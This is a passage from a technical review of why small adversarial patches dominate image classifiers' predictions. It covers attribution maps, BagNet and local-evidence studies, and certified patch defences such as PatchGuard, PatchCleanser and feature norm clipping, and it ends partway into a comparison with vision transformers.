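Grad-CAM passes this test more clearly when the evidence is concentrated. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), where the evidence lies in a hand, it scored 0.081, against 0.211 for random deletion. In *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees by bark texture, it scored 0.298 against 0.342. In both cases, the variant Grad-CAM++ drew sharper maps than Grad-CAM but was less faithful, so a tight bright spot around a patch doesn't prove that the map is accurate.

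Grad-CAM also misses pixels that matter. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) traced ConvNeXt's evidence for each class back to the pixels of bird photographs. On the deletion test, its method beat the best of three Grad-CAM-type methods by about 24.5 percentage points.

Some of the usual scores for attribution maps are unreliable. One popular score, average drop, measures how much confidence the classifier loses when the map is used to dim the image. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested this score with a meaningless map that assigned 0.5 to every pixel except two. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, including ResNet-18 and VGG11, the meaningless map scored about as well as real maps.

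Domeniconi and colleagues then built a benchmark with a known answer by pasting geometric shapes onto busy backgrounds that carried no information about the class. Networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes. Of the scores compared, average drop had the weakest correlation with a map's true quality. A test that removes pixels both brightest first and dimmest first did much better, and it did not score the meaningless map highly.

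### Reading a bright or dark patch

How to interpret a patch's colour depends on the map and the network. In the table, each map is for the class the network predicts.

| Map | Patch is bright | Patch is dark |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Small changes to its pixels would change the score | Small changes would do little, but removing the patch might do a lot |
| Grad-CAM, average pooling and one linear layer | Locations under the patch supply much of the positive evidence | The positive evidence is at other locations, where the patch may have produced it |
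| Grad-CAM, several fully connected layers | Channels active there favour the class on average, though this location may contribute nothing | The location may still contribute |
| Occlusion | Covering part of the patch lowers the score | No small part is indispensable, but the whole patch may be |

To show that a patch caused the label, a researcher has to remove enough of it. Chen and colleagues found that masking 75% of the pixels in the region they located undid the attacker's label in over 99.9% of cases.

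A bright patch on a Grad-CAM map does not identify the mechanism either. In ResNet-50, a bright location could have an unusually long feature vector, or one of ordinary length that is well aligned with the class weights. A dark patch can be more informative. If a ResNet predicts a randomly chosen target class while the patch is dark on that class's map, most of the evidence must have reached the average pooling layer through locations outside the patch. This is possible only because the receptive fields of those locations overlap the patch.

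## How much ordinary classification already rests on small regions

One possible explanation for a patch's dominance is that convolutional networks label ordinary photographs by adding up evidence from small regions, so the patch only has to add more evidence. Tests on photographs without a patch can show how far the networks work this way.

### BagNet, a classifier built on small squares

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, asked how accurate a classifier can be without relating one part of a photograph to another. They based BagNet, the ResNet-50 variant with small receptive fields, on the bag-of-words method from text analysis, which counts the words in a document and ignores their order. Before deep learning, image classifiers did the same with a vocabulary of small visual patterns. The best of them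 reached 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label was among their five highest-scoring classes for 75% of images.

BagNet computes a 2,048-channel feature vector from each square of the photograph, without using a fixed vocabulary, and a linear layer converts that vector into a score for every class. The squares overlap and measure 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, depending on the version. The network then averages the scores over all the squares, as ResNet-50 does with its local logits, but each of BagNet's scores depends only on the pixels of one square.

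BagNet's top-5 accuracy was 87.6% with 33-pixel squares and 80.5% with 17-pixel squares, the latter about the same as AlexNet's. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correct label came first for 61.3% of photographs with BagNet-33, 55.1% with BagNet-17 and 41.4% with BagNet-9, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50.

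A 33-pixel square covers 2.2% of a photograph, about the same share as Karmon and colleagues' patches. But BagNet averages over hundreds of squares, so its accuracy does not show that a single square is usually enough to classify the image.

BagNet's design lets researchers trace a wrong label to the squares that produced it. Brendel and Bethge examined several photographs that both BagNet-33 and VGG16 misclassified. In a picture of a miniskirt, prominent lettering led to the label "book jacket", a class that BagNet identifies mainly by the text on the cover. In a picture of a cleaver, the green edges of cucumber pieces led to "Granny Smith", the apple. Some correct labels rest on equally odd evidence. BagNet often identifies the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up.

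These errors are the closest natural counterpart to a patch attack, because a small region determined the label while the main object was in view. But the examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how common such errors are.

### Do standard networks add up local evidence too?

BagNet's accuracy shows that small regions can be enough for classification, but VGG16 and ResNet-50 may not rely on them. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared the networks in several ways. The logits of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 had correlations of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 with those of VGG16. Brendel and Bethge rightly treat this as only a first hint, because two accurate classifiers will give similar scores however they arrive at them.

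Brendel and Bethge next scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which creates a new image with similar local patterns in different places. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled images were much harder for people to recognise. The test favours VGG16, because the algorithm creates each image by matching statistics of a VGG network's hidden layers. They note that the algorithm does not work with ResNets and DenseNets, so the result provides little evidence about those networks.

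The masking test is more direct. If a network simply adds up local evidence, covering several distant squares at once should lower the logit by the sum of what each costs when covered alone:

$$z(x) - z\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(z(x) - z(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the logit of a class, $x$ is the photograph and $\delta_i$ is the change that covers square $i$. The equation holds exactly for BagNet when the covered squares are further apart than the width of its receptive field. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a network, five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one.

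Brendel and Bethge (2019) divided each photograph into a grid and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which covered a quarter of the image. They then measured how closely the drop in the network's score from covering all these squares together correlated with the sum of the drops from covering each one separately. The two would be equal if the squares affected the score independently. VGG16 showed little interaction between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Because correlation ignores scale, a network could pass this test even if covering the squares together always lowered the score by twice the sum of the separate drops.

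In ResNet-50, these interactions must arise before the final average pooling, so the pooling doesn't make the whole network a sum of evidence from separate image regions.

BagNets and standard networks tend to depend on the same parts of a photograph. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's heatmaps to choose 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and masked them before running other networks. Masking the squares chosen with BagNet-17 lowered the average probability of the leading class to 0.151 in VGG16, 0.263 in ResNet-50 and 0.371 in ResNet-152. The best of four attribution methods computed from the tested networks themselves lowered it less, to 0.162, 0.379 and 0.479. In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) likewise found that ordinary networks and networks trained only on small crops produced nearly identical heatmaps.

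### How few pixels are enough?

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from images without changing the network. They looked for a sufficient subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its original label above a threshold when the average colour replaces all the other pixels. For CIFAR-10's small images, the search tries masking each remaining pixel, permanently masks the one whose removal lowers the confidence least, and repeats. For ImageNet, it saves time by ranking the pixels with a gradient and masking many at once.

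On CIFAR-10, the pixel subsets averaged less than 5% of the image at 99% confidence. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Four people shown CIFAR-10 images reduced to 5% of their pixels classified only 19.2% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

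Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the reduced images alone. A ResNet18 trained and tested on selected 5% pixel subsets of CIFAR-10 images reached 94.96% accuracy, compared with 95.17% for one trained and tested on full images. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, accuracy was 51.27%. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with 77.45% for the original network on full images.

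They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that generalise to new images. The retraining result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the search keeps the pixels that best support the first network's prediction, and the choice of pixels can itself reveal that prediction. A new network could learn to read the label from which pixels remain, as well as from their colours. The comparison with random pixels does not rule this out, because a random choice of pixels carries no information about the prediction.

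The subsets were also specific to the network that produced them. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random initialisation, reached only 25.8% on them. A universal patch, by contrast, can work on several networks if the attacker optimises it against all of them.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) report in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that more recent networks can classify images from even fewer pixels. They tested 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, looking for a small set of pixels that preserved the top label, whatever the confidence. The average set covered 5% to 8% of the image for three versions of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network, 13% to 14% for three versions of ResNet-152, and 23% to 25% for three Inception networks.

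The 23.9% for Inception v3 is more than twice Carter and colleagues' figure, even though Kelly and colleagues set an easier condition, so the size of a "minimal" set depends heavily on the search method. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified ImageNet images had larger sets, by about 2.6% of the image area. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a small set may mean only that a network classifies mostly blank images well.

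The most important difference between Carter and colleagues' pixels and an adversarial patch is that the pixels have blank surroundings. A few pixels are enough to produce a label when nothing else in the image supports another one, but a patch has to produce its label while the banana is still in view. Their pixels are also scattered over the image, whereas a patch must fit all its evidence into one place.

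### Sums, combinations and a few strong channels

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided photographs into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest were blurred. ResNet-50 needed 7.3 squares on average, about 15% of the image. The search found an average of 6.8 different sets per photograph, so any of several groups of regions can be enough to produce the same label.

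They then removed squares from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the original confidence. They found about 297 per photograph for ResNet-50 and 5,360 for ConvNeXt-T, a small ConvNeXt. In ResNet-50, losing part of a set usually destroyed the confidence, so Jiang and colleagues compare its behaviour to logical ANDs and ORs instead of a linear sum. Softmax could cause some of this abruptness, since they measured probabilities and not logits.

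Much of the difference came from normalisation, the step that rescales values between layers. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation, which ConvNeXt uses, rescales the channels together. When Jiang and colleagues switched a ConvNeXt with 3 by 3 filters from layer to batch normalisation, the count fell from 3,090 to 673, and the strongest channels in the network's last block became much more dominant.

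Jiang and colleagues did not test patches, so it remains open whether batch normalisation makes a network easier to attack. Their result suggests that it might, because a patch also works partly through large activations. But they compared channels with one another, whereas a patch has to outweigh other locations.

### How large is a "local" region?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs from 16 broad categories into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled the squares. This destroys a photograph's overall layout but keeps what is inside each square. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept. Twenty people did the same task, viewing each image for a fifth of a second.

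| Classifier | 9 squares, about 75 pixels wide | 36 squares, about 37 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |

The basic ResNet-50 needed the structure inside the larger squares but not the overall layout. Even the smaller squares were wider than those BagNet-33 uses, so a ResNet-50 does not classify photographs as BagNet does, although their architectures are nearly the same. ResNet-50's useful evidence seems to come from regions about 75 pixels wide, each covering 11% of the photograph. The smaller squares cover 2.8% each, closer to the size of a typical patch.

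Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these edges may themselves disturb a network. The modern training recipe often alters the training images in similar ways, which could explain part of the improvement.

Results for VGG networks are harder to reconcile. In Brendel and Bethge's tests, VGG16 behaved the most like BagNet, so shuffling an image's pieces should barely reduce its accuracy. Yet *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) found that most networks classified shuffled images well and that VGG and Inception networks were among the exceptions. Shuffling creates a grid of false edges that texture synthesis does not, which could explain the difference. VGG16's fully connected layers could also make it sensitive to where each piece is placed.

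Doshi and colleagues avoided obvious false edges by generating pictures whose 16 square pieces form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. A network scores only if it recognises both animals in a pair, so it cannot rely on the pieces alone. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, near chance, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Even in ResNet-50's last layer, features were more similar for two pictures made from the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal. The pictures imitate paintings, so some failures may be due to the unfamiliar style.

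Relying on local regions differs from relying on texture, although researchers often treat the two together. The usual texture test combines the outline of one object with the surface of another and records which one the network names. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found many of these images hard to recognise and introduced a cleaner test. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. An eye or a wheel is a local shape, so a patch that imitates one does not depend on the network having a texture bias. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained to favour shape responded to shuffled pieces much as an ordinary network did.

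### From local evidence to a winning patch

If a network's decision is close to a sum of local evidence, an attacker only needs to put a lot of evidence in one place. Karmon and colleagues' finished patches often looked like miniature versions of their targets, which fits this account. The lettering on the miniskirt also fits, as does the finding that ResNet-50's features depend more on the pieces of a picture than on their arrangement.

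Adding up local evidence can explain why a small region affects the label, but not how it comes to outweigh the rest of the image. In Brown and colleagues' control experiment, a picture of a real toaster also supplied local evidence, yet it did far worse than the optimised patch.

Brendel and Bethge's results suggest that ordinary photographs don't require such imbalance. They replaced each local score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a suitable threshold, top-5 accuracy dropped by only 3 to 4 percentage points. BagNet can therefore classify clean images almost as well without the exact strength of each square's support for a class. A patch can exploit that strength because the standard network doesn't limit it. This difference between patches and clean images is one reason BagNet has become a base for defences.

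Tests on clean images also don't predict which networks a patch can fool. By the sum-of-evidence account, ResNet-50 should be harder to attack than VGG16 because it combines distant parts of a photograph more. But in tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 both lost nearly all their accuracy, and ResNet-50 kept only a few points more. Interaction between distant parts can even help an attacker, because it lets the patch change how the network responds to the rest of the photograph.

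## Altering the receptive field, the pooling or the image

If one part of a classifier lets a patch dominate, changing that part should weaken the patch's effect. Defences against patches make such changes, so they can help test what causes the dominance, although their designers wanted protection and often changed several parts at once.

Robust accuracy is accuracy against a stated attack, so it can fall when someone finds a better attack. Certified accuracy counts only the images on which a proof rules out a successful attack by any patch up to a given size, so a better attack cannot lower it. A low certified accuracy may mean that the network is vulnerable, or that the proof is too weak to show that it isn't.

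### Small receptive fields with an ordinary average

A small patch can dominate a prediction even when receptive fields are narrow. In BagNet-17, a patch covering 2% of the image can reach only 36 of the 676 locations, but the model averages its local logits without limiting their size, so extreme values at those 36 locations can still change the prediction.

Clipped BagNet, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2020, sets such a limit. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defence replaces each local logit $u$ with

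$$\tanh(0.05\,u - 1)$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A local logit of 20 becomes 0, one of 60 becomes 0.96, and anything much larger becomes almost exactly 1. At each location it reaches, a patch can give its target a lead of at most 2 over the correct class. If the patch reaches $k$ locations, the label is safe whenever the correct class leads by more than $2k$ over all the others. For 36 locations, that is a lead of 72.

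Few photographs meet this condition. On ImageNet, Clipped BagNet had a clean accuracy of 49.5% but a certified accuracy of only 7.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. Clipping stops a single location from deciding the label, but each location the patch affects can still contribute a score up to the limit.

### Removing the strongest window

PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues' own defence, discards the suspicious scores using a method they call robust masking. It first sets negative local logits to zero, so that a patch can erase evidence for the correct class but cannot push it below zero. Then, for each class, it slides a window across the map and adds up that class's local logits inside the window. The window is as large as the area a patch of the assumed size can affect, which is 6 by 6 locations for a 2% patch on BagNet-17. The defence removes each class's highest-scoring window,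 adds up that class's remaining logits, and predicts the class with the largest sum.

The attacker then faces a dilemma. Let $t$ be the evidence for "toaster" outside the area the patch controls, and $e$ the evidence the patch creates inside it. The defence removes a window containing some amount $e'$. Because it always picks the window with the most evidence, $e'$ is at least as large as $e$, and the toaster's remaining evidence is

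$$s = t + e - e' \le t$$

No patch can leave the toaster class with more evidence than the scene provides outside the patch. Suppose the rest of the photograph supplies 30 units of toaster evidence. If the patch adds 1,000, the defence removes the window containing the patch, and 30 units remain. If the patch adds only 5, the defence might remove a harmless window containing 8, which leaves 27. Removing a window that covers only half the patch doesn't help the attacker either, because the defence removes that window only if it holds at least as much evidence as the window containing the whole patch.

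The correct class can lose evidence twice. At worst, the patch erases everything in its own area, and the defence then mistakenly removes the strongest of the remaining windows. To certify a photograph, Xiang and colleagues try every possible position of the patch. At each one, they check that the correct class still has more evidence after both losses than any wrong class has outside the patch. This gives the following results on ImageNet:

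| Patch size | Clipped BagNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, certified | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 13.4% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| 2% | 49.5% | 7.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 54.1% | 19.7% |

Masking reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Most of the drop from ResNet-50's 76.1% comes from the small receptive field, since BagNet-17 reached 56.5% without a defence.

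The table doesn't show whether the small field or the masking provides the protection. Xiang and colleagues varied only the masking on ImageNette, using BagNet-17 and 2% patches throughout. They let the defence remove a window only if it held more than a share $T$ of the class's evidence, which raises the limit on a wrong class from $t$ to $t/(1-T)$.

| Threshold $T$ | Most evidence a wrong class can have | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
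|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $t$ | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.6 | $2.5\,t$ | 95.5% | 38.7% |
| 0.8 | $5\,t$ | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 (no masking) | no limit | 95.5% | 0% |

With the receptive field fixed at 17 pixels, the guarantee weakens steadily as the limit on the patch's evidence rises, and disappears when there is no limit. This is good evidence that a small receptive field with plain averaging guarantees nothing. It doesn't show that a printable patch would fool BagNet-17 on every image, because the proof assumes that local logits can be any size, while real pixels can only produce logits within a limited range.

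Xiang and colleagues also varied the receptive field while keeping the masking. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 6.2% of the image, certified accuracy was 20.6% with a field of 33 pixels, 26.8% with 17 and 37.5% with 9, although clean accuracy fell from 87.9% to 75.0%. On ImageNette the differences were small, and the smallest field did worst against 1%, 2% and 3% patches because it lost more accuracy than it saved. The CIFAR-10 result fits the receptive-field explanation, but some of it follows from the method. A wider field requires a larger window, so the proof has to assume that the patch controls more of the map, whether or not a real patch would.

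### How much of PatchGuard's gain comes from training

PatchGuard differs from Clipped BagNet in both its masking and its training. Xiang and colleagues first trained BagNet normally, then for 20 more passes over the training data while masking the region with the most evidence for the true class. This trains the network to use evidence from other regions, which it must rely on when a patch covers the strongest region or the defence masks it.

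They also reported results without the extra training, which allows a rough division of the gain for 2% patches:

| | ImageNet, certified | ImageNette, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet, ordinary training | 7.1% | 60.9% |
| Robust masking, ordinary training | 13.3% | 83.8% |
| Robust masking, extra training | 26.0% | 86.7% |

Masking produced nearly all of the improvement on ImageNette, but about two thirds of the improvement on ImageNet came from training. With 1,000 classes, the correct class probably leads by less, so the spread of the network's evidence matters more. The published ImageNet figures therefore overstate what changing the aggregation alone can do, although that change still nearly doubled certified accuracy.

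### Limiting the length of feature vectors

Both defences above need a network with small receptive fields. Yu and colleagues kept the ordinary ResNet-50 and limited the length of its feature vectors instead, a method they call feature norm clipping. Their rule is

$$g_{i,j} = \frac{f_{i,j}}{\|f_{i,j}\|}\,\min\big(\|f_{i,j}\|,\ \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big)$$

where $\overline{\|f\|}$ is the average length of the vectors in that feature map. A vector longer than $\alpha$ times the average keeps its direction but shrinks to that length, and shorter vectors stay the same. With $\alpha$ at 1.1, nothing in the map can be more than 10% longer than average. They applied the rule after every residual block. It adds no learned weights and about 5% more computation, but it does require a pass through the training data to readjust the network's normalisation statistics.

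Such a strict limit is workable because ordinary classification hardly depends on extreme values. When Xiang and colleagues limited ResNet-50's local logits to the range from 0 to 5 on ImageNette, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. BagNet-17's accuracy fell more, from 95.9% to 87.9%. They suggest that networks with small receptive fields make fewer correct local predictions, so the correct class depends on large values from those few.

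Yu and colleagues tested clipping with universal toaster patches covering 5% of the image. They optimised the patches against the modified network, so the attacker's calculations took the clipping into account. They treated several other defences the same way:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch after Brown and colleagues | Accuracy with LaVAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
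| No defence | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Feature norm clipping, $\alpha = 1.1$ | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Robust masking of the last map | 67.0% | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Masking the most salient pixels | 42.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% |
| Smoothing abrupt pixel changes | 69.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Clipping raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 59.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Inception v3 improved by almost the same amount, from 0.4% to 59.6%. Switching the target class from "toaster" to "black swan", "water jug" or "paper towel" changed ResNet-50's robust accuracy by only a few points.

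The condition derived earlier for a successful patch helps explain why clipping works. At the measured change of 3.39 times the average vector length, a patch affecting 15 locations had to align with its target about as well as the clean evidence aligned with the correct class. If clipping limits every vector to 1.1 times the average length, the change at a typical location is at most about 1.5 times the average. A patch affecting 15 locations must then align about 2.2 times as well as the clean evidence does. Some patches can still do this, particularly when the clean evidence is weak.

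One of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined fits this account. The correct label was "chocolate sauce", and clipping shortened the patch's feature vectors as intended, yet the network still gave the wrong label. They suggest that the sauce had too little distinctive texture, so its own feature vectors were short, and clipping does not lengthen short vectors.

The patch's shape also affected robust accuracy, which was 58.3% against a square patch and 55.4% against a strip of the same area that was four times as wide as it was high. A strip influences more of the map, so it depends less on a few long vectors.

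### What clipping changes besides length

Feature norm clipping provides the strongest evidence so far that large activations help a patch dominate the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the final averaging step. Clipping is applied after every block, so it weakens the patch before its influence has spread through the later layers. Yu and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell when they clipped too few layers, even though they always clipped the last block.

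Their test of robust masking on the unmodified ResNet-50 comes closer to isolating the last step. The masking window covered 4 by 4 of the last map's 49 locations, about a third, and the layers before that map were unchanged. A patch could still influence every location, so the defence had no guarantee, but accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 33.8%. On the photographs that masking recovered, the evidence for the correct class was still present after every convolutional layer, and the patch outweighed it only when the network combined the locations.

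The attack changed the other half of the masked network's correct labels. ResNet-50's wide receptive fields are a likely reason, because a patch that affects about 15 to 20 locations can leave some of its evidence outside a window of 16. Masking also removes genuine evidence, so clean accuracy fell by 9 points.

Clipping may succeed partly because it weakens the attack used to test it. Yu and colleagues show that shortening a vector shrinks the gradient passing through it by the same factor and also removes most of the gradient along the vector's own direction. They present this as evidence that the patch has less influence. But the attacker uses those gradients to improve the patch, so the optimisation may have stopped short of the best patch. The robust accuracy of 59.6% was measured against two attacks and is not guaranteed to hold against others.

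The group has since extended the method, which Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) renamed feature norm suppressing in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing*. *FNS*, by jschenthu, provides code for three versions. The code runs its attacks against the modified networks and adds tests on object detection with patches covering 8% of the image. Combining clipping with training on patched images works better than either alone.

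### Covering parts of the photograph

The remaining defences alter the image and leave the classifier's layers unchanged. Smoothing abrupt pixel changes gave almost no protection once attackers accounted for it. Masking the most salient region worked better but often removed the object as well, and accuracy on clean images fell to 42.4%.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers the patch without having to find it. The defence prepares a grid of overlapping square masks, spaced so that at least one fully covers a patch of the assumed size wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the masks are placed $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. With 36 masks on a 224-pixel photograph and a patch 32 pixels wide, each mask is 64 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the image.

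The defence applies each mask to a separate copy of the photograph and classifies the copies. If all 36 copies receive the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every mask in the set. If all the doubly masked versions of a copy keep that copy's label, the defence returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

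Suppose the network labels the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks. Now someone adds a patch:

- At least one mask covers the patch completely. That copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean photograph, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask.
- A copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch. One of the second masks will cover it, and the label will change to the correct one, so the wrong label fails the test.
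- A wrong label cannot be unanimous in the first round, because of the copy in which the patch is covered.

The method therefore returns the correct label whether that label starts in the majority or the minority. Certifying a photograph requires only the clean image and its true label. If the network classifies the image correctly under all 666 combinations (630 pairs and 36 single masks), no patch of that size can succeed.

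### Does the evidence for the right label survive?

Certification under PatchCleanser also tests whether a network can classify a photograph with part of it hidden. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 81.6% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 53.0% against 2% patches. So for about two thirds of the photographs it classified correctly, the network was still correct with any two of PatchCleanser's masks in place, which together can hide 16% of the pixels. A 2% sticker hides far less, so a lack of remaining evidence cannot explain why a patch changes the prediction on these photographs.

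The photographs that fail certification may also contain enough evidence, because a single wrong label among the 666 causes a failure. Attacks test this more directly. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches 32 pixels wide. The patches reduced the accuracy of an undefended vision transformer (a type of network that does not rely on convolution) to 0.0%, and double masking recovered the correct label for 62.2% of the photographs. For ResNet-50, Han and colleagues' experiment also suggests that enough evidence remains outside the patch, since covering the patch restored most of the lost accuracy.

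These results only partly support the claim that a patch merely outweighs the scene. Covering the patch removes its influence on both its own locations and all others, so the results show that the scene's evidence is still present in the pixels, but not whether it reaches the final average intact when the patch is visible. Robust masking on ResNet-50 showed that the correct evidence was still present after the last convolution for about a third of photographs. For the others, the patch may have altered the scene's evidence before that point, or the masking may have removed too little of the patch or too much of the scene.

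Images also contain a limited amount of spare evidence. MRCert extends PatchCleanser's approach to three and four masks so that it can give a guarantee even for an image that already carries a patch. Zhou and colleagues compared it with *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster method related to PatchCleanser that can apply double masking to an intermediate feature map as well as to the image. Both used the same vision transformer, and the figures below are roughly the share of ImageNet photographs that it labels correctly under every combination of masks.

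| Number of masks | 16-pixel patches (0.5% of the image) | 32-pixel patches (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| Three | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Four | 38.7% | 15.6% |

### When the evidence sits in one place

Traffic signs are a counterexample because the part that distinguishes one sign from another is often small. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and certified only 4.8% of test images with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a smaller convolutional network.

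They traced the failures to the centre of the sign. On the smaller network, one mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while any of the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden. Under actual attacks, the defence reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented.

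Saxena and colleagues then trained the same networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and its accuracy under attack with the defence rose to 85.7%. The masks and the certification procedure stayed the same, so the gain came from training. The original 4.8% therefore depended on both how much evidence the signs contained and how much of it the network had learned to use.

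This also makes PatchCleanser's ImageNet figures harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues' networks had extra training on images with random squares cut out, so their tolerance of masks comes partly from that training. An ordinary ResNet-50 might tolerate masks less well, even if a patch fools it in the same way.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch covering about 2% of the image, placed anywhere.

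| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Levine and Feizi's voting | ResNet-50 on strips of the image | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | Vision transformer | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Vision transformer | 81.3% | 39.5% |

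MRCert's figure is lower because its guarantee is stronger. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can certify a clean photograph in advance, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the same check always fails on an image whose label a patch has already changed. With 16-pixel patches from a real attack, MRCert certified 35.1% of such images and PatchCURE certified none.

Lyu and colleagues report higher numbers for CertMask, 69.8% with a ResNet-50 and 75.5% with a vision transformer, after only one round of masking. Their masks cover every possible patch position exactly six times. If the predictions on the masked copies differ, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none.

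As described, this rule does not guarantee the correct label. For a 2% patch, CertMask's formula gives 1,176 masks. Six cover the patch completely, but many others cover part of it, and a partly covered patch may fail to fool the network. The correct label could then appear seven times or more, and the defence would return the attacker's label because it is the majority. It is safer to read the CertMask figures as the share of photographs that the network recognises under any single mask. They would then add support for the view that the scene's evidence survives, but would not set a new record for certified accuracy.

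The gap between PatchGuard and PatchCleanser does not measure the effect of receptive fields, because the two defences work too differently. PatchGuard limits the patch's reach inside the network, which lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. PatchCleanser removes the patch before the image reaches the network and can use any classifier. In the two PatchCleanser rows, which use the same patch size, the vision transformer's certified accuracy is 9 points higher than ResNet-50's, and its clean accuracy is about 2 points higher.

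## Is convolution responsible? Comparisons with transformers and large-kernel networks

Vision transformers use little or no convolution, so comparing them with convolutional networks can help show how much of a patch's influence comes from convolution. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square into a vector, called a token. It adds a class token, which corresponds to no square and accumulates information for predicting the label. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens, an operation called attention, and a linear layer predicts the label from the final class token. Any token can therefore influence any other from the first layer, whereas in ResNet-50 a patch's influence spreads gradually through the layers.

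Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, write the averaging step as

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}}$$

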